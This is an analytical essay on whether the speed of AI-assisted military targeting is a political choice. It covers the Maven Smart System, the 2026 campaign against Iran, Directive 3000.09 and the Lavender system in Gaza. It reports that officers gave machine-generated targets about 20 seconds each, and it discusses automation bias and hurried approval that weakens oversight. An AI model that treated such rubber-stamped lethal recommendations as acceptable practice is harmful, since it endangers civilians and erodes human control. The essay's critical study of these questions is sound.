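# The speed of military decisions: political choice or technological necessity?

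## How strike decisions are made and which steps AI speeds up

Military decision speed is how quickly an armed force acts against an enemy after receiving information about it. Commanders have long tried to shorten that interval, and since the late 2010s several armed forces have used artificial intelligence to try to do so. Their software picks out objects in drone video, merges reports from many sensors, ranks possible targets and drafts plans of attack.

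People disagree about whether anyone could slow military decisions down. Some see the acceleration as a political choice. They argue that governments pursue speed because it is a form of power, so governing the pace of decisions matters more than governing autonomous weapons alone. Others argue that rivalry leaves no state free to go slower, because its opponents would gain an advantage that no government could accept. A strike involves many separate tasks, and software has shortened some of them enormously and others hardly at all, but both sides tend to talk about speed as if it were one quantity.

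### The kill chain

A *kill chain* is the series of steps from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result. In a student guide, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, describe a cycle of six phases: the commander's objectives, the development and ranking of targets, an analysis of which weapons could do the job, the commander's decision, the mission, and the assessment. Staffs use this cycle for deliberate targeting, which covers targets they know in advance and may keep on file for years before anyone attacks them. When a target turns up too late for the plan, they switch to dynamic targeting, because the target may drive away in ten minutes. The Joint Chiefs' doctrine (2018) lists the steps for dynamic targeting as find, fix (pin down the location), track, target and engage.

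The US software that now covers most of these steps grew out of Project Maven. The Pentagon founded the project in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first mainly to find objects in drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took its place and built the Maven Smart System, which displays intelligence on a single map-based screen and lets staff act on it. The system is a *decision-support system*, software that gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. According to the Washington think tank CSIS's explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at the US headquarters for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

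The first step is finding possible targets. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. Computer-vision models now scan the feeds and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a possible target. This speeds up the search and covers footage that would otherwise go unwatched.

An analyst then has to identify the object. This means confirming that the box contains a missile launcher and not a lorry, and comparing the picture with radar, intercepted signals and older reports. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven's daily work, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If he is even roughly right, software that only fetches and lines up the data could remove most of the labour from this step while leaving the judgement to the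 analyst.

Next, intelligence and operations staff prioritise targets by asking which losses would hurt the enemy most and which of their own units could attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes commanders using a large language model, software that reads and writes ordinary text, to list radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers and rank them by strategic importance. Maven also proposes aircraft or launchers for each target and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike.

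A military lawyer checks whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain. British doctrine adds a policy adviser. As an essay in War on the Rocks explains, the legal adviser addresses whether forces could lawfully strike, and the policy adviser addresses whether they should. The essay gives the example of an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also exploring a ceasefire through a back channel, so killing him would end the talks. Software is reportedly used in the legal step as well. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Guardian report that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

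A commander approves the strike, and how senior that commander must be depends on the target. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* classes a target as sensitive when the likely harm to civilians exceeds a threshold for notifying national authorities. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told reporters that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, and that AI tools cut processes that took hours or days to seconds, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Both statements can be true if the processes he meant come before approval.

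The next step is to carry out the strike. A Maven user can send the order from the same screen, but the aircraft still has to reach the target. A B-2 bomber attacking Iran from the continental United States makes a 37-hour round trip. Analysts then assess the damage and decide whether to attack again. Klare writes that the software can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, which restarts the process.

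Some of the time saved has little to do with AI in the narrow sense. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that people used to do this work across eight or nine separate systems, moving detections from one to the next by hand. Putting everything on one screen would have saved time even without machine learning.

The Pentagon wants the same integration across all its forces. Its plan, called Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2, now CJADC2, with the added C for "combined" to include allies), would connect sensors, commanders and weapons on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a permanent budgeted programme and tied it to this plan. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related fire-control network. Progress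 on the plan is well behind its ambition. CSIS reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still lacked a framework to guide the work and had not set concrete goals for tracking it.

### Four measures of speed

When officials call a force "faster", they may have any of four quantities in mind:

- *Tempo* is the rate at which a force completes cycles of observing, deciding and acting, relative to its opponent. The idea descends from the observe-orient-decide-act loop of the US Air Force colonel John Boyd.
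- *Time per decision* is how long the responsible person has to examine one case before acting.
- *Throughput* is how many decisions an organisation completes in a given period.
- *Adoption speed* is how quickly new technology gets through testing and approval and into service.

An invented example shows the different measures of speed. Ten officers each work ten hours a day and spend one hour on each target, so together they complete 100 reviews a day. Aircraft leave once a day, so the full cycle takes 24 hours. The opponent's cycle takes 48 hours.

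Suppose the headquarters adds ten more officers. Throughput doubles to 200 reviews a day, but officers still spend an hour on each target and aircraft still leave once a day. If the headquarters instead keeps only five officers and gives them 30 minutes per target, time per decision halves. Throughput and tempo stay the same, because the officers still complete 100 reviews a day and the aircraft still leave on schedule. If the opponent cuts its own cycle to 24 hours, the first force loses its lead in tempo even though its own process hasn't changed. And if the headquarters approves a replacement computer system in one month instead of twelve, but the new system works no better than the old one, only adoption speed has increased.

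Real figures often don't separate these. The best-known measure of Maven's productivity comes from exercises of the US 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. The comparison doesn't show whether the software did 99 percent of the work or each person gave each target less attention, which matters a great deal to anyone worried about time per decision.

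Militaries can also be far slower to adopt AI than to act in combat. A January 2026 Pentagon strategy requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. But *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) notes that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

### How approval comes to look like the obstacle

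In another invented case, a kill chain lasts 12 hours. Analysis takes 6 of them, approval takes 2 and moving the aircraft takes 4. Software then makes the analysis 100 times faster.

| Step | Before | After | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 6 h | 3.6 min | 50% | 1% |
| Approval | 2 h | 2 h | 17% | 33% |
| Moving aircraft | 4 h | 4 h | 33% | 66% |
| Total | 12 h | about 6 h | 100% | 100% |

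A hundredfold improvement has made the whole chain about twice as fast. Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If a fraction $p$ of the total time becomes $k$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

If analysis takes half the total time ($p = 0.5$) and AI makes it 100 times faster ($k = 100$), the whole process becomes 1.98 times faster. Even instant analysis would only make it twice as fast. Claims that AI has cut some process "from hours to seconds" can therefore be true even when the strike doesn't happen much sooner.

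Officers still take two hours to approve a strike, but approval now makes up a third of the wait, up from a sixth. The aircraft account for more of the wait, but shortening that part means buying faster aircraft or basing them closer, which takes years and a lot of money. Because an order is enough to shorten approval, a commander looking for another hour to save will probably look there first, even if the officers were using those two hours well.

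A higher volume of cases adds a second kind of pressure, which the table doesn't show. Suppose analysts used to send 4 cases a day for approval and now send 400. The organisation can expand the approving staff a hundredfold, cut the time spent on each case to a hundredth, or leave 396 cases a day in the queue. It will be reluctant to leave them there if it has just paid for the software.

### The 2026 campaign against Iran

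The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026, while Israel carried out its own strikes. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), The News International's reprint of an early March Washington Post story, cites three people familiar with the Maven Smart System who said it was providing targeting and target prioritisation in real time. Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, was embedded in the system. The Pentagon was then cutting ties with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the military planned to keep using Claude until it had a replacement.

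CENTCOM confirmed that it was using AI tools but didn't say which. In May, Stanley told a conference that the operation had used Maven to strike "13,000 targets in 38 days". Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, which reported the speech, adds that use of the system peaked at around 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text a language model reads and writes). That figure measures how heavily staff used the software and can't be converted into a number of targets.

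The most famous figure is 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave it on 2 March as the number of targets US forces had struck, in a Defense Department briefing published as *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. Those targets included a school in Minab, where more than 170 people died. Kane and Chaudhry use the same number for the targets that CENTCOM generated and prioritised with Claude and Maven. The Post reported, according to The Decoder, that the system had suggested hundreds of targets. No official has published how many targets software proposed, how many of those a commander approved, or how many of the approved targets came from Maven.

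Caine's briefing suggests that many of the targets did not come from software that day. He called the operation the culmination of "months, and in some cases, years of deliberate planning" against them. According to Defense One (2026), the first targets on CENTCOM's list included headquarters, missile sites, air defences and ships, and most headquarters do not move. Even with the plan finished, 9 hours and 37 minutes passed between the president's final order and the first strikes. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, says in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the thousand targets need not be due to AI.

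CSIS is less careful, and calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That conflicts with Cooper's own comparison, reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). He put the effort at nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" bombing that opened the Iraq war in 2003. If US forces managed about half as much 23 years earlier without this software, Maven cannot have multiplied the number of possible strikes by ten. The tenfold figure matches an unnamed official's claim in Manson's book about how much computer vision speeds up targeting, so it more likely describes how many targets a staff can process.

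The War on the Rocks essay divides the day by the thousand strikes and arrives at roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. The arithmetic is right, but the result is the average interval between strikes. It equals the time per decision only if one person decided every case, one after another, on the day itself. Twenty teams working in parallel around the clock would have had almost 29 minutes for each target, and officers who approved a fixed site weeks earlier could have spent hours on it. The same average is also consistent with some targets getting less than 86 seconds.

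The figure of 5,000 targets a day also goes back to Manson. According to GZERO Media's (2026) summary of her reporting, Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 with them. This increase fits the same unnamed official's claim that language models made targeting five times faster. The figure describes Maven's capacity, not the number of strikes in Iran, and no figure in the official record comes near it.

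That record consists mostly of CENTCOM's running totals of targets struck: about 6,000 in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), more than 11,000 in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and more than 13,000 in the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) of 6 April, day 38. Later writers often report the last total as 13,000 "strikes", which is imprecise because one target can take several weapons. Caine spoke of tens of thousands of munitions in the first two days alone. Subtracting each total from the next gives the approximate pace.

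| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–13 | 5,000 | 420 |
| Days 14–29 | 5,000 | 310 |
| Days 30–38 | 2,000 | 220 |

A CSIS estimate in Al-Monitor (2026) is similar, at 300 to 500 targets a day once the campaign had settled down after three weeks. So US forces hit the most targets on the day they had spent months preparing for, and by the last nine days they were striking fewer than a twentieth of the number that Maven could supposedly process. The totals alone can't explain the decline. Crews need rest, aircraft need repair, munitions run down, the obvious targets go first, and commanders may have wanted fewer strikes. But if the 5,000 figure is anywhere near right, the speed of analysis did not limit the campaign.

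## Speed and autonomy told apart

Public argument about military AI has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Maven falls outside that description because a commander approves each strike. Anisha Mohammed, an undergraduate at Oxford, thinks that the debate therefore overlooks the larger change. Her essay, Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration*, appeared in April 2026 and contains the plainest statement of the claim that speed is the central problem. She presents no new data, so the claim depends on her argument, which runs roughly like this:

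- Commanders and political leaders keep formal authority over the use of force.
- Software changes how they use that authority. It filters what they see, attaches confidence scores to its suggestions and leaves them less time to think.
- Rules about autonomous weapons apply only when a machine selects and attacks a target by itself, so they don't touch any of this.

Mohammed concludes that the central issue is "not autonomy alone, but the governance of speed itself".

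Officials agree that people keep formal authority. The claim about software is harder to assess because it combines two separate effects, filtering and hurrying. A program could rank targets badly and still leave an officer a week to study the ranking. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) discuss filtering in *Meaningful Human Command*, where they describe an AI system that merges sensor data into a shared picture for commanders. The system recommends nothing but still influences what commanders decide. Hepworth and colleagues add that this is true of any information a person assesses. That would include a paper map, so influence alone can't be the problem.

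Mohammed also worries that when the screen shows a high-confidence target, an officer who disagrees may look reckless and one who waits may look incompetent. She offers no evidence for this, although experiments on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, are partly relevant.

Even if all her premises are true, they show only that rules about autonomy aren't enough. To prove that speed is the central issue, she would also have to show that lack of time does more damage than bad data, loose rules or careless checking.

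### What the US directive covers

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is a good test of whether rules about autonomy miss strikes that people approve. Hepworth and colleagues call its definition of an autonomous weapon the most commonly cited one, though no definition is universally accepted. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (US Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. A drone that attacks any T-72 it finds is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the model.

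The directive requires designers to build both types so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them before they enter service. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon is designed to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or request new instructions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

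Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) emphasised that this isn't a ban. It's unclear how often anyone has used the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review since the original directive of 2012. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to say whether any had.

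The directive doesn't apply to mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or systems that aren't weapons, such as a database of possible targets. If Pentagon lawyers treated the database as part of a weapon, the whole would probably count as a semi-autonomous weapon, which doesn't need senior review. The definition of semi-autonomous weapons allows a machine to cue potential targets to operators as long as an operator selects the ones to attack.

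The directive also sets no minimum time for that selection. The ten officers in the earlier example had an hour for each of their 100 daily cases. With 1,000 cases a day they would have six minutes for each, and with 18,000 they would have 20 seconds. An operator still selects every target at all three volumes, so the weapon remains semi-autonomous under the directive.

The law of war still binds those officers, and the directive requires anyone who authorises the use of such a weapon to take appropriate care. An officer who spends 20 seconds approving each target may well be breaking the law of war. But the shortage of time wouldn't trigger the senior review, so Mohammed is right about this rule.

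The Pentagon may soon change the directive. In May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing that the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive wasn't designed for. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. In early June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish copy of a Bloomberg report. In mid-September, after that deadline, Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive as current policy.

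### Four combinations

If speed and autonomy are separate, it should be possible to find each without the other.

| | A machine selects the target | A person approves the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Active protection system on a tank | Israeli target-generating systems in Gaza |
| Slow | Naval mine | Ordinary deliberate strike |

A tank's active protection system uses radar to detect an incoming rocket and fires a projectile to destroy it. A rocket-propelled grenade flying at 300 metres per second from 150 metres away arrives in half a second, so the crew have no time to approve the shot. Few people object, because the target is a munition, not a person. The main danger is that fragments will hit soldiers or bystanders near the tank, but a commander can reduce this risk by deciding when to switch the system on. The Pentagon seems to take a similar view, since its directive exempts operator-supervised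 weapons from senior review if they defend a crewed vehicle against objects such as incoming missiles.

Planners can take months to decide where to lay a naval mine, and it may then lie on the seabed for years before a ship's magnetic field or engine noise sets it off. Part of the danger comes from this slowness, because the longer the mine waits, the less the planners can know about the ship that eventually passes, which may be a ferry. The Hague Convention of 1907 on contact mines addresses this problem by requiring an unanchored mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. Making the planners deliberate for longer beforehand wouldn't achieve the same thing.

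Staff planning a deliberate strike may have weeks to examine the target and still get it wrong. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, a US bomber sent to strike a Yugoslav arms agency hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead and killed three people. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that his staff had used a flawed method to locate the agency, that none of the databases for checking targets had the embassy's correct location, and that nobody in the review process noticed either mistake. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check the agency's location.

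### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli army's software in Gaza matters most for Mohammed's argument because humans reportedly approved its output in very little time. Much of the public evidence comes from *Lavender*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham that the Israeli magazine +972 published with its sister publication Local Call in April 2024. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and been directly involved with the software.

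The reporting describes three systems. *The Gospel* (Habsora in Hebrew) picks out buildings that militants may be using. A former intelligence officer quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* called it "a mass assassination factory". *Lavender* marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. *Where's Daddy?* monitors the people Lavender has marked and alerts the army when they return home, often to their families.

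Senior officers had wanted faster targeting before the war. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, wrote a book under a pseudonym complaining of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. The phrase appears in Progressive Hub's *Israel is using AI to direct its bombing terror campaign*, a repost of Abraham's investigation. Once the war began, an intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said "they were always pressuring us" to supply more targets.

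According to Fortune (2024), the army had previously limited such killings to senior operatives it had vetted. Lavender's list also included junior ones. +972 Magazine reported that the army "almost completely relied" on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, when it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. An intelligence unit had checked a random sample of its results and concluded that it was 90 percent accurate. Officers didn't have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had picked someone. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces a passage in which one source says staff normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man.

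At 20 seconds per name, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. But a hundred officers working ten hours a day could have spent half an hour on each name and finished in less than three weeks. So if the report is accurate, the length of the list didn't force the army to decide that quickly. It could have assigned more reviewers or bombed fewer people each day.

The army disputes the account. The Washington Times (2024) reported that on the day the investigation appeared, the army said it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives. In its reply to the Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The army denied that this was a list of people cleared for attack, and it rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands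 of people. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently. Four days later, a spokesman defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information before operations, according to UPI (2024).

The two sides therefore agree that Lavender exists, that it supplies information about suspected militants and that people formally approve the strikes. They disagree about how carefully those people check. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, judged that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautioned that outsiders can't fully verify the reports without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) raised a different problem, finding that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. More time would fix this only if officers used it to look for better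 evidence.

If the army is right, Gaza isn't a case of hurried approval, and Mohammed loses her best example. If the officers are right, Gaza strongly supports her point about autonomy rules, because a directive like the American one wouldn't have applied to a target database. It only partly supports her point about speed, because if an officer only has to confirm that the target is a man, taking an hour to do it won't save many people. On the officers' account, the army had also decided to target junior members, accept a known error rate and bomb men in their homes, decisions it could have made without being in a hurry.

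### Whether speed requires autonomy

Speed and autonomy may be separate today but become inseparable as war gets faster. People need some minimum time to make even a simple decision. When they have less than that, a force must either let a machine decide or not fire. The Pentagon made this argument in its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, writing that the speed of future warfare, together with adversaries' advances in AI, "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report. At the May hearing, Michael gave the example of an interceptor in space that could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch.

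That seems right for missiles, because the incoming weapon sets the deadline. Nothing comparable explains the reported 20 seconds in Gaza. A man who has just come home may leave again, so the army may have had to strike quickly, but it could have examined the evidence that he was a militant days earlier. The officers described pressure from their own side, and a government can change how many targets it demands from its staff.

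Letting a machine decide sometimes moves human deliberation earlier rather than eliminating it. Hepworth and colleagues argue that as machines become more autonomous, the human role shifts from controlling each action to commanding, which means setting the aim and the limits in advance, as an officer does with subordinates. A tank crew does something similar when it switches on the tank's protection system before driving into range. People can therefore spend hours deciding whether and how to use a weapon that reacts in half a second.

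This only works if the commander can foresee what the machine will do. That is often realistic in air defence, where there are few types of target and they behave predictably. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that developers train the newer AI systems instead of programming them, and that nobody can reliably predict how these systems will behave outside their training conditions. Yet there are now proposals to extend autonomous targeting to ground operations and cities, where it is hardest to know what the machine will encounter. Commanders there would still have to decide in advance.

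### Whether other properties matter more

Joseph Chapa, a research fellow at the Applied Ethics Center of the University of Massachusetts Boston, agrees that the debate puts too much weight on the degree of autonomy, but he emphasizes factors other than speed. He testified on 16 September 2026 at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which is a human rights body of the US House of Representatives. According to Oliverio, Chapa said that three things matter more than the degree of autonomy: whether the system relies on statistical inference, whether it can fail in the context where people use it, and whether they can audit it.

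These questions identify what is worrying about Lavender better than its speed does. As its critics describe it, the system infers from data that someone is probably a militant, and officers approve the result without seeing why. Poor auditability also makes it hard to learn from mistakes. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that the Pentagon, when pressed about civilian deaths in reportedly AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, said it couldn't determine whether its forces had used AI. After the Belgrade bombing, by contrast, the CIA could trace the error to the specific method and databases responsible.

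A formula shows how Chapa's concerns relate to Mohammed's. Suppose software proposes $N$ targets, a fraction $e$ of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a fraction $c$ of the wrong ones. The number of wrong targets that get through is

$$N \times e \times (1-c)$$

The reported figures for Lavender are $N = 37{,}000$ and $e = 0.1$, if everyone on the list is treated as a proposed target. With these figures, 3,700 wrong targets get through if reviewers catch no mistakes, and 1,850 if they catch half. Software that was wrong only 1 percent of the time would let 370 through without any review. To match that with the original software, reviewers would have to catch nine mistakes in ten.

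Chapa's questions are mostly about $e$ and whether anyone can know it. Higher throughput raises $N$, while a shorter time per decision usually lowers $c$. Review time therefore matters most when the software is often wrong and a careful reviewer would notice. It matters much less when the file doesn't contain evidence of the mistake, as in Belgrade. Auditability can't replace review time, because a record that nobody can read before the strike can only help prevent later mistakes. Other witnesses at the hearing were closer to Mohammed's position and warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, spoke of the "approval button".

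Some harms of delegation have nothing to do with speed. Hehir argues that autonomous weapons can't tell a combatant from a child or recognise that someone is surrendering. Better software might overcome both limits, but she points out that a machine able to tell friend from foe could also hunt down particular people or groups, and that regimes and terrorists could acquire it. A weapon that waited an hour before each attack would raise the same problems, so rules about speed can't replace rules about autonomy. Mohammed can accept that these problems exist, since she calls concerns about full autonomy "not unfounded" and says only that autonomy *alone* isn't the issue.

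Her argument is more convincing if "speed" means time per decision. She also writes about operational tempo and the pace at which software produces targets, but a force with enough reviewers can increase both without cutting the time for each case. Rules like Directive 3000.09 do not address the officer who formally makes the decision but has too little time, or no obligation, to check what the machine proposes. A minimum review time would address only the lack of time. If the officers' account of Gaza is accurate, such a minimum would have changed little there unless the army had also required them to read the intelligence.

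## In what sense speed is power

A government that thinks the faster side wins is unlikely to accept a minimum review time or any other rule that slows it down. "Speed is power" can mean that a force that acts sooner gains power over its enemy. It can also mean that a leader who sets a short deadline gains power over people on the same side, because anyone who might have objected runs out of time. One can happen without the other, as when a president rushes a decision past the legislature without getting ahead of the enemy.

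### Boyd's loop

The usual argument that speed gives power over enemies comes from John Boyd, who first applied it to fighter aircraft. He wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy quickly, so that its pilot could choose when to fight and turn sharply enough to make an attacker overshoot. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a collection of his briefing slides, he extended the idea to whole armies.

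The OODA loop is named after the initials of its four steps. A pilot *observes* another aircraft, *orients* by working out from training and experience what it is doing, *decides* on a manoeuvre and *acts*. The action changes the situation, so the pilot has to observe again.

Boyd advised operating at a faster tempo than the enemy or, "better yet", getting inside the enemy's loop. Suppose Blue attacks a village at nine o'clock, and Red needs three hours to learn of the attack, choose a response and issue orders. Red's reserve sets off for the village at noon. That would have been the right response at nine, but Blue has since left and cut the road behind it. Red's next order will also be late, and based on contradictory reports. Blue gains extra moves, and Red also understands less after each round. Boyd expected such an enemy to overreact to some moves and underreact to others until its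 organisation collapsed.

His examples include the German attack on France in 1940 and the American F-86 fighter's record against the MiG-15 in Korea. Neither shows the effect of speed alone, because the French had sent many of their best divisions into Belgium, away from the main attack, and many of the American pilots were better trained than the Chinese and North Koreans they fought.

The Pentagon now speaks of *decision advantage*, the military benefit of deciding sooner or better than the opponent. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, argues that AI moves the source of military advantage from the weapon to the process that decides when to use it. Even with the same missile, targeting that takes minutes instead of hours gives the enemy less time to move or hide. She finds similar thinking among Chinese strategists, who write about "intelligentized warfare". Watson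 doesn't measure the effect of speed, but she argues that the decisive edge will go to a force that can also "deliberately regulate its own tempo".

### Whether Boyd meant raw speed

Many people who have studied Boyd think the popular version of his theory is too crude. *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) quotes Frans Osinga, a Dutch officer who wrote a book on Boyd. Osinga grants that the emphasis on speed is "not incorrect", but says Boyd was mainly interested in how organisations adapt. Someone who reacts fast but is still constantly surprised hasn't learned anything about the opponent. If Red cut its delay from three hours to one but went on believing that Blue wanted the village, it would send its reserve to the wrong place sooner.

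In *Shaping and Adapting*, US Marine major Tremblay complains that the military has come to value absolute speed over relative speed. The difference matters because a force can gain relative speed by slowing the enemy as well as by speeding up, and one of Boyd's slides recommends doing both. If both sides take 24 hours per decision cycle, a force can double its relative tempo by cutting its own cycle to 12 hours, or by jamming radios and planting decoys until the enemy needs 48. Slowing the enemy leaves the force's own officers as much time per decision as before.

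Timing can also matter more than speed, as *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (Government of Canada, 2023) and *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Daniels, 2021) both argue. A platoon that opens fire as soon as the first lorry appears has decided faster than one that waits for the whole column to enter the ambush, but it will probably do less damage. Daniels adds that a force can run through its own loop so quickly that it loses touch with what the opponent is doing.

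Both camps can quote Boyd's own work. According to *Influence strategies*, an essay on his briefings, he produced 319 slides before his final presentation and used the phrase "OODA loop" by itself on only five pages, without ever defining it there. *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* says that as late as 1989 he still described a simple sequence of four steps. He later drew a single sketch of the loop, and *Boyd's OODA Loop* argues that it looks very little like the popular circle. Armies don't follow the circle in practice. A division might need 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out, so going around the circle would take at least 36 hours, but divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted much faster because they never stopped observing.

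Speed was more than incidental, since "faster tempo" is on the slide. But another slide lists rapidity as one of the four qualities that help people adapt, along with variety, harmony and initiative.

AI could gain speed at the expense of the other three. White (2026), of the US Army War College, describes systems that reduce the loop to "predict-act". A commander sets a confidence threshold in advance, and the machine acts whenever a prediction crosses it. An enemy who learns which signs trigger the machine can feed its sensors false ones and so choose what it does, however fast it acts.

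### Who has time to object

Inside a state, the person who sets the deadline largely decides who can be consulted. Suppose a legal adviser needs 20 minutes to assess a proposed strike, the defence minister needs two hours, an allied government needs a day and the legislature needs four days. If the head of government asks for a decision within an hour, only the legal adviser can contribute, even though the others keep their formal powers.

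Britain's decisions on Syria are an example. After a chemical attack near Damascus in August 2013, David Cameron recalled Parliament, which voted 285 to 272 against military action. Two days later Barack Obama announced that he would ask Congress before striking. Congress still hadn't voted when Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and the strike never took place. In April 2018, after another chemical attack, Theresa May joined American and French strikes while the House of Commons was on its Easter break. When she told MPs afterwards that speed had been essential, it was too late for them to do more than criticise her decision.

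American law gives the president more time to act before he needs Congress's approval. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires him to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress has authorised them or extended the period. The 38 days of strikes on Iran fell within that limit. Congress can pass a resolution to end a war sooner, but the president can veto it.

Officers also use delay to resist orders. In June 1999 General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, wanted troops to block the runways at Pristina airport in Kosovo, where Russian soldiers had arrived first. Michael Jackson, the British general on the ground, refused and appealed to London. Clark failed to get Washington's support for a confrontation, and NATO left the runways open. Jackson didn't have the authority to overrule Clark, but he had time to call people who did. A legal adviser often has a weaker power to delay. She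 can't forbid a strike, but she can ask for another hour of surveillance.

None of these deadlines depended on AI, so leaders can use haste against their own side without software. But software could make haste easier to justify. Once it has shortened the preparation for a strike, political debate can look like the obstacle, just as approval does in a faster kill chain. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that faster cycles change how politicians control force and how military decisions gain legitimacy. They also worry that competition to adopt AI will make institutions less tolerant of evaluation and debate, but this is a judgement they don't test.

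Their second worry concerns adoption speed, which involves a similar contest over deadlines. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* quotes Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, telling an audience at SpaceX to "question every requirement, delete the dumb ones, and accelerate like hell". Some requirements surely are dumb, but a requirement to test a system before use also gives the testers their only say, which they lose if the system enters service first.

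Delay doesn't always serve good ends. In 1994 governments at the United Nations argued for weeks over what to do about Rwanda while militias killed hundreds of thousands of people. People still disagree about whether Obama was right to hold off on striking Syria in 2013, because Syria later used chemical weapons again.

### Virilio on speed and politics

In *Speed and Politics* (1977), the French theorist Paul Virilio based his account of political power on movement, whereas most theories of the state begin with wealth, law or violence. In his view, rulers gain power by moving troops, goods and orders faster than their rivals can, and by controlling the roads and ports that other people use. He called the study of speed *dromology*, from the Greek word for a race, and rule by the fastest *dromocracy*.

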